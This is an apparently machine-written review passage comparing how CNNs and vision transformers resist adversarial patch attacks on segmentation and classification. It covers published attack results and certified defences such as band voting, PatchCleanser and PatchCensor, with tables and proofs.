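Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement*, optimised a 150×150 patch in the lower right corner of each image. They used the weights of each network, so this was not a transfer test. In one setting, the attacker tried to make the network give every object the label of a class absent from the image. The table gives the mean intersection over union (mIoU) between the network's output and the attacker's target labels. This is the area where both assign a class divided by the area where either does, averaged over classes. A higher mIoU means the network is more vulnerable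 to the attack.

| Backbone | Segmentation head | Attention | Overlap with the attacker's target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | UPerNet | none | 5.9 |
| ResNet-101 | FCN | none | 7.0 |
| PoolFormer | FPN | none | 9.6 |
| Swin | UPerNet | within windows | 20.8 |
| ResNet-50 | Nonlocal | whole image, in the head | 40.4 |
| ViT | Segmenter | whole image | 74.6 |
| DeiT | UPerNet | whole image | 79.2 |

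The head, which turns the backbone's features into labels, varies along with the backbone, but three rows with the same UPerNet head still differ by more than 70 points. PoolFormer, which is built like a transformer but averages neighbouring positions instead of using attention, was nearly as robust as the CNNs. The ResNet-50, a CNN with one attention operation added at the end, was far less robust than the ResNet-101, which has none. The ranking therefore follows the reach of attention more closely than the division into CNNs and transformers. However, the networks were trained differently, and a corner patch favours the CNNs because their distant outputs depend little on it.

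Yuan and colleagues also changed the attention itself. They replaced each score A with

A′ = ½ · (A / (1 + |A|) + 1) · ln((N − 1) · T / (1 − T))

where N is the number of positions and T is a limit, set to 0.3. The fraction A / (1 + |A|) always lies between −1 and 1, so A′ lies between 0 and the logarithm. Even if one position has the highest possible score and all others have 0, its weight after the softmax is exactly T. Raising the raw score further can't undo this, as it could with the smoothed attention of Gu and colleagues.

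Combining the limit with randomly dropping half of the attention weights reduced the attacker's overlap from 79.2% to 51.7% for DeiT and from 40.4% to 14.6% for the ResNet-50 with attention. Clean mIoU fell by less than one point. Two attacks aimed at the modified attention were no more successful against the modified DeiT. Because the comparison holds the rest of the network fixed, it is good evidence that attention spreads the damage.

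DeiT is still weak after the change, possibly because the limit applies to one token at a time. In a network with 1,024 tokens of 16×16 pixels, the patch can fill 81 tokens. If those 81 all reach the highest score and the rest have the lowest, the patch gets 97% of the weight.

### Seven patches on seven segmentation networks

Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025) tested transfer in *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*. They used 2,975 street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset to make one universal patch for each of six CNNs and for SegFormer, a transformer, then tested every patch on all seven networks with new scenes. Each patch was 200×200 pixels in the centre of a 1024×2048 image, about 2% of the image. The table gives mIoU with the correct labels, in percent, so here higher values mean more accurate segmentation.

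| Network | Random patch | Its own patch | Most harmful of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-L | 89.96 | 79.14 | 89.82 |
| PIDNet-M | 86.19 | 73.16 | 86.13 |
| PIDNet-S | 86.52 | 77.91 | 86.29 |
| ICNet | 65.55 | 62.04 | 65.38 |
| BiSeNetV1 | 71.10 | 65.05 | 71.15 |
| BiSeNetV2 | 68.44 | 29.91 | 68.44 |
| SegFormer | 81.18 | 44.91 | 80.97 |

No patch made for one network lowered another network's score by even a quarter of a point compared with random noise. This was true between the CNNs and the transformer, and also among the three PIDNets, which are versions of one design. SegFormer would have seemed almost immune if it had been tested only with patches made for other networks, but the patch made for it lowered its score by 36 points.

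When a network was attacked with a patch made for it, the damage ranged from 3.5 points for ICNet to 38.5 for BiSeNetV2. Both are CNNs, and SegFormer fell between them. In the example images, the CNNs mislabelled pixels near the patch, while SegFormer's errors spread to distant parts of the scene, as one would expect from the results of Yuan and colleagues.

The networks weren't matched in size or training. Shekhar and colleagues also trained the patches for 30 rounds in batches of six images on the CNNs, but for 15 rounds with one image at a time on SegFormer, because of its memory needs. They rescaled and flipped the street scenes during training but always pasted the patch unaltered in the centre, so the results don't show how well a printed patch would work from an angle or in poor light.

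An attacker with access to the weights and the image can also do more damage than universal patches show. On the same dataset, Yuan and colleagues attacked a SegFormer with a patch a quarter of that size, made separately for each image and placed in a corner. It reduced mIoU from 78.6% to 23.6%, though the two groups may have used different versions of the network and input sizes.

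## What can be proved about patches

Attacks give only an upper limit on a classifier's robust accuracy, while certified defences give a lower limit. For a given image, they prove that no patch of a certain size can change the correct answer, whatever its colours and position. Certified accuracy is the share of test images with such a proof. The proofs nearly always apply to a procedure that runs a network on many partly hidden copies of the image, not to the network alone.

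### Voting over narrow bands

In Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, the procedure is a vote that Levine and Feizi had designed with CNNs in mind. For an image 224 pixels wide, it works like this:

1. Make 224 copies of the image. Each shows a band of b = 19 neighbouring columns, starting at a different column, and the rest is black. Bands that run off the right edge continue on the left.
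2. Classify every copy with a network trained on such bands.
3. Count each label as one vote and output the label with the most votes.

A patch m pixels wide overlaps a band only if the band starts at one of the patch's m columns or one of the b − 1 columns before the patch, so it can touch at most m + b − 1 bands. For a 32×32 patch, which covers 2% of the image, that is 32 + 19 − 1 = 50. The other 174 copies contain no patch pixels, so the network labels them as it would without the attack.

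At worst, the attacker moves all 50 votes from the winning label to the runner-up. The winner loses 50 and the runner-up gains 50, so the lead shrinks by 100. The answer is safe if

votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > 2(m + b − 1) = 100

If the correct label has 160 votes and the next has 50, an attack that can change 50 votes leaves the correct label with at least 110 and the other with at most 100. If they start with 150 and 60, the attack could leave the correct label behind by 100 to 110, so the image gets no certificate. Wider bands show more of the object, but a patch can touch more of them. With b = 37, a patch can change 68 votes, so the lead has to exceed 136 for the image to be certified.

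The proof holds for any classifier. Architecture matters only through the number of bands the network labels correctly.

### ViTs and ResNets under the vote

Salman and colleagues compared three pairs of networks. Starting from released weights, they trained each network for 30 more epochs on ImageNet images cut down to random 19-pixel bands, using the same stochastic gradient descent settings for all six. The table gives accuracies in percent. WRN-101-2 is a ResNet with wider layers.

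| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean, ordinary network | Clean, with voting | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch | Seconds per 1,024 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 12 | 69.8 | 50.6 | 24.1 | 19.8 | 16.9 | 39.8 |
| ViT-T | 5 | 72.0 | 52.3 | 27.3 | 22.9 | 19.9 | 6.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 76.1 | 51.5 | 22.8 | 18.3 | 15.3 | 149.5 |
| ViT-S | 22 | 79.7 | 63.5 | 36.8 | 31.6 | 27.9 | 14.0 |
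| WRN-101-2 | 126 | 78.9 | 61.4 | 33.3 | 28.1 | 24.1 | 694.5 |
| ViT-B | 86 | 81.7 | 69.3 | 43.8 | 38.3 | 34.3 | 31.5 |

The ViT leads at every patch size in all three pairs, although it is the smaller network in each. Against a 2% patch, it leads by 3.1 points in the smallest pair, 13.3 in the middle pair and 10.2 in the largest.

Part of the speed comes from dropping hidden tokens. A 19-pixel band crosses two or three columns of 16-pixel tokens, so only 28 or 42 of the 196 tokens contain any of the image. Salman and colleagues attach the position vectors and then drop the other tokens, which barely changes accuracy. With a seventh of the tokens, the attention step takes about a forty-ninth as much computation. A ResNet has to process the black area too, and ViT-S was more than ten times as fast as ResNet-50. Using only every tenth band cut ViT-B's time to 3.2 seconds and its certified accuracy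 against a 2% patch to 36.9%.

Salman and colleagues also expected attention to help accuracy, because it can focus directly on the visible strip, while a CNN's field of view grows over many layers. Their comparison can't establish this, because only the fine-tuning was the same for both families. The ViTs started from DeiT weights, whose training recipe includes CutMix and Random Erasing, and the ResNets started from standard TorchVision weights. A network already trained on images with missing rectangles may learn to classify images from narrow bands more easily.

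The width of the training bands also favoured the ViTs. ResNet-50 had lower certified accuracy than ResNet-18, which has half as many parameters, so 19-pixel bands were probably a poor choice for it. When Salman and colleagues trained it on 37-pixel bands, its certified accuracy rose from 18% to 27%. ViT-S gained only 1.3 points from the best width. The ViT was then about 6 points ahead, so band width accounts for more than half of the original gap. Starting ResNet-50 from a DeiT-style recipe might close some of the rest.

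### Hiding the patch

Keeping only a band visible hides more than 91% of the image. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) hides far less, using square masks arranged so that at least one covers the whole patch wherever it is. Against a 39×39 patch (3% of the image), it can use 36 masks in a 6×6 arrangement, each 69 pixels wide. Two of them together hide at most 19% of the image.

The defended classifier applies each of the 36 masks separately and outputs the predicted label if all the predictions agree. Otherwise, for each mask whose prediction differs from the majority, it keeps that mask in place and adds every mask in turn as a second one. If all these second predictions match the differing label, it outputs that label. If no differing label passes this test, it outputs the majority label.

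An image is certified if the network labels it correctly under each of the 36 masks and each of the 630 pairs of masks, which takes 666 checks on the clean image. If an attacker then adds a patch, at least one first mask hides it completely, so the 36 results can't all agree on a wrong label. A wrong label can't pass the second test, since one of the second masks also hides the patch and gives the correct label. If the correct label is in the minority, it passes the second test, because all the second results for the mask that hides the patch are correct. The output is therefore always correct.

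Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, ran this defence on a ResNet, a ViT and a ConvNeXt. They trained each for ten epochs on images with two masked squares. One version placed the squares at random, as in the original PatchCleanser. The other, called Greedy Cutout, used a short search to pick the masks that raised the network's loss the most. The table gives ImageNet results in percent for the 36-mask arrangement, with clean accuracy taken from the 2% setting.

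| Network | Parameters (millions) | Training masks | Clean | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNetV2-50 | 25 | random | 81.2 | 59.2 | 54.3 | 50.9 |
| ResNetV2-50 | 25 | greedy | 80.9 | 63.9 | 58.9 | 56.6 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 28 | random | 82.2 | 63.1 | 58.3 | 55.0 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 28 | greedy | 81.1 | 66.5 | 61.8 | 59.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86 | random | 83.2 | 65.2 | 61.2 | 58.1 |
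| ViT-B/16 | 86 | greedy | 82.0 | 65.6 | 63.1 | 62.3 |

Certified accuracy is much higher with masking than with the vote, and the gap between ViTs and CNNs is smaller. The ViT usually leads, but it has three times as many parameters as either CNN. With greedy masks, ConvNeXt-T comes within 3 points of the ViT and beats it by 0.9 points against the smallest patch. Better masks raised the ResNet's certified accuracy against a 3% patch by 5.7 points, to within 1.5 points of a ViT trained on random masks. The ViT's lead was clearer on CIFAR-10 with patches covering 2.4% of the image, where it reached 92.0%, compared with 87.3% for ConvNeXt and 84.3% for the ResNet.

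The gap between ViTs and convolutional networks may depend on how much of the image the defence hides, with ViTs gaining most when very little is left. This is only a plausible reading, because the two studies used different sizes and starting weights.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) includes a third kind of network, ResMLP, which cuts the image into tokens but has no attention. Under PatchCleanser with a 2% patch, ResMLP reached 53.8% certified accuracy, against 53.0% for a ResNetV2-50 and 62.1% for ViT-B/16. Tokens alone therefore don't produce the ViT's lead, but attention or model size could.

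Their own defence appears to do much better, at 75.5% for the ViT and 69.8% for the ResNet. It uses a single round of masks that covers every patch position k = 6 times. If the labels disagree and one label appears exactly six times, the defence outputs that label. Otherwise it outputs the majority label. Their theorems prove the coverage, but that doesn't make the rule safe. If exactly one of the copies where the patch is still visible is labelled correctly, the correct label's count rises to seven, and the defence outputs the majority label, which the attacker may control. The PatchCleanser figures are therefore safer to compare.

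The most recent evidence comes from traffic signs and doesn't cover transformers. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) found that PatchCleanser certified only 4.8% of signs with an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, because one mask can hide the digits of a speed limit. Training with pairs of the defence's masks raised this to 60.0%. They trained each network once and tested 2,000 images, but the 55-point gain is too large to be noise and is several times larger than any gap between architecture families in this section.

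### Sensitivity and reach

Some theoretical arguments suggest that transformers should be harder to protect than convolutional networks. One concerns the Lipschitz constant, a measure of worst-case sensitivity to small input changes (Luo, 2025, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*). A function has Lipschitz constant K if moving its input by a distance d never moves its output by more than K · d. Convolutions and ReLU layers have finite constants, but Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in 2021 that dot-product self-attention has no finite constant when its inputs are unbounded.

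A small example with three single-number tokens, 0, c and −c, shows why. Each token serves as its own query, key and value. The first token's scores are all 0, so its output is the average of the three tokens, which is 0. If the first token moves to a tiny value ε, its scores with the other two become εc and −εc, and weight shifts from −c towards c. The output rises by about ε(1 + 2c²)/3. The slope is 67 for c = 10 and 6,667 for c = 100, so no single K works for every c.

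Dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant on unbounded inputs, which rules out one way of proving robustness for a plain ViT. This doesn't make the ViT fragile on real images, because pixel values are bounded and layer normalisation limits the size of the vectors that enter the attention step. A finite constant doesn't help a CNN much against patches. If each score has constant K, the label is safe as long as the winning score leads by more than 2K times the L2 length of the change. For a 16×16 patch that length can reach 27.7, so the lead has to exceed about 55 times K. An ordinary ResNet-50 has a finite constant and still lost nearly all its accuracy in Croce and Hein's search over positions.

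Attention's global reach is not enough on its own to explain DeiT's weakness. One token can influence all the others in a single attention layer, so an attacker who controls it can affect the whole image directly. But MLP-Mixer also connects all tokens to each other in one layer, and Gu and colleagues found it about as hard to fool as a ResNet-50.

In a CNN with a small receptive field, a patch can provably affect only a limited number of the final features. If each final feature depends on a region r pixels across and neighbouring features are s pixels apart, a patch of width m can affect at most (m + r − 1)/s features in each direction, rounded up. With r = 17, s = 8 and m = 32, that is 6 × 6 = 36 of the 26 × 26 = 676 features. A defence can limit how much those 36 features contribute to the answer.

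The drawback of small receptive fields is that no feature covers the whole object. Xiang and colleagues put the best clean accuracy of such defences at about 55% on ImageNet, when undefended networks reached 80% to 90%. PatchGuard, one of the strongest, certified 26.0% of images against a patch covering 2% of the image, with a clean accuracy of 54.6%. An ordinary ResNet-50 has no such guarantee, because its receptive field is larger than the image and a patch can in principle affect all 49 positions of its last feature grid. Positions far from the patch depend on it less, which fits the low fooling rates for patches in corners.

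### Easier to fool, easier to certify

A DeiT is often easier to fool than a ResNet with one optimised patch, yet ViTs usually have higher certified accuracy. These results are compatible because an optimised patch tests what the network does when adversarial pixels enter its attention, while the certificates depend only on how well it classifies clean images with parts missing. The voting proof assumes that every band the patch touches is lost, and the masking proof relies on copies in which the patch is hidden. Gu and colleagues had already found that DeiT handles randomly corrupted tokens, which also carry little useful information, better than a matched ResNet does.

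Both results fit Gu and colleagues' account of attention, in which the weights depend on the content of the tokens. A mask removes the attacker's token before the softmax can give it a high weight.

*PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2021) builds a defence on this idea, using the ViT's tolerance of missing tokens to make up for its weakness to attacks. It runs a ViT repeatedly, each time blocking attention to a different region, so that at least one run ignores the patch. If all runs agree, the defence accepts the answer, and otherwise it raises an alarm. It certified 67.1% of ImageNet images against patches covering 2% of the image, without retraining. That figure isn't comparable with the ones above, because the defence only has to detect the attack, not recover the correct label. An attacker can still force it to keep raising alarms.

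The protection belongs to the whole procedure, so a ViT taken out of it is as exposed as before.
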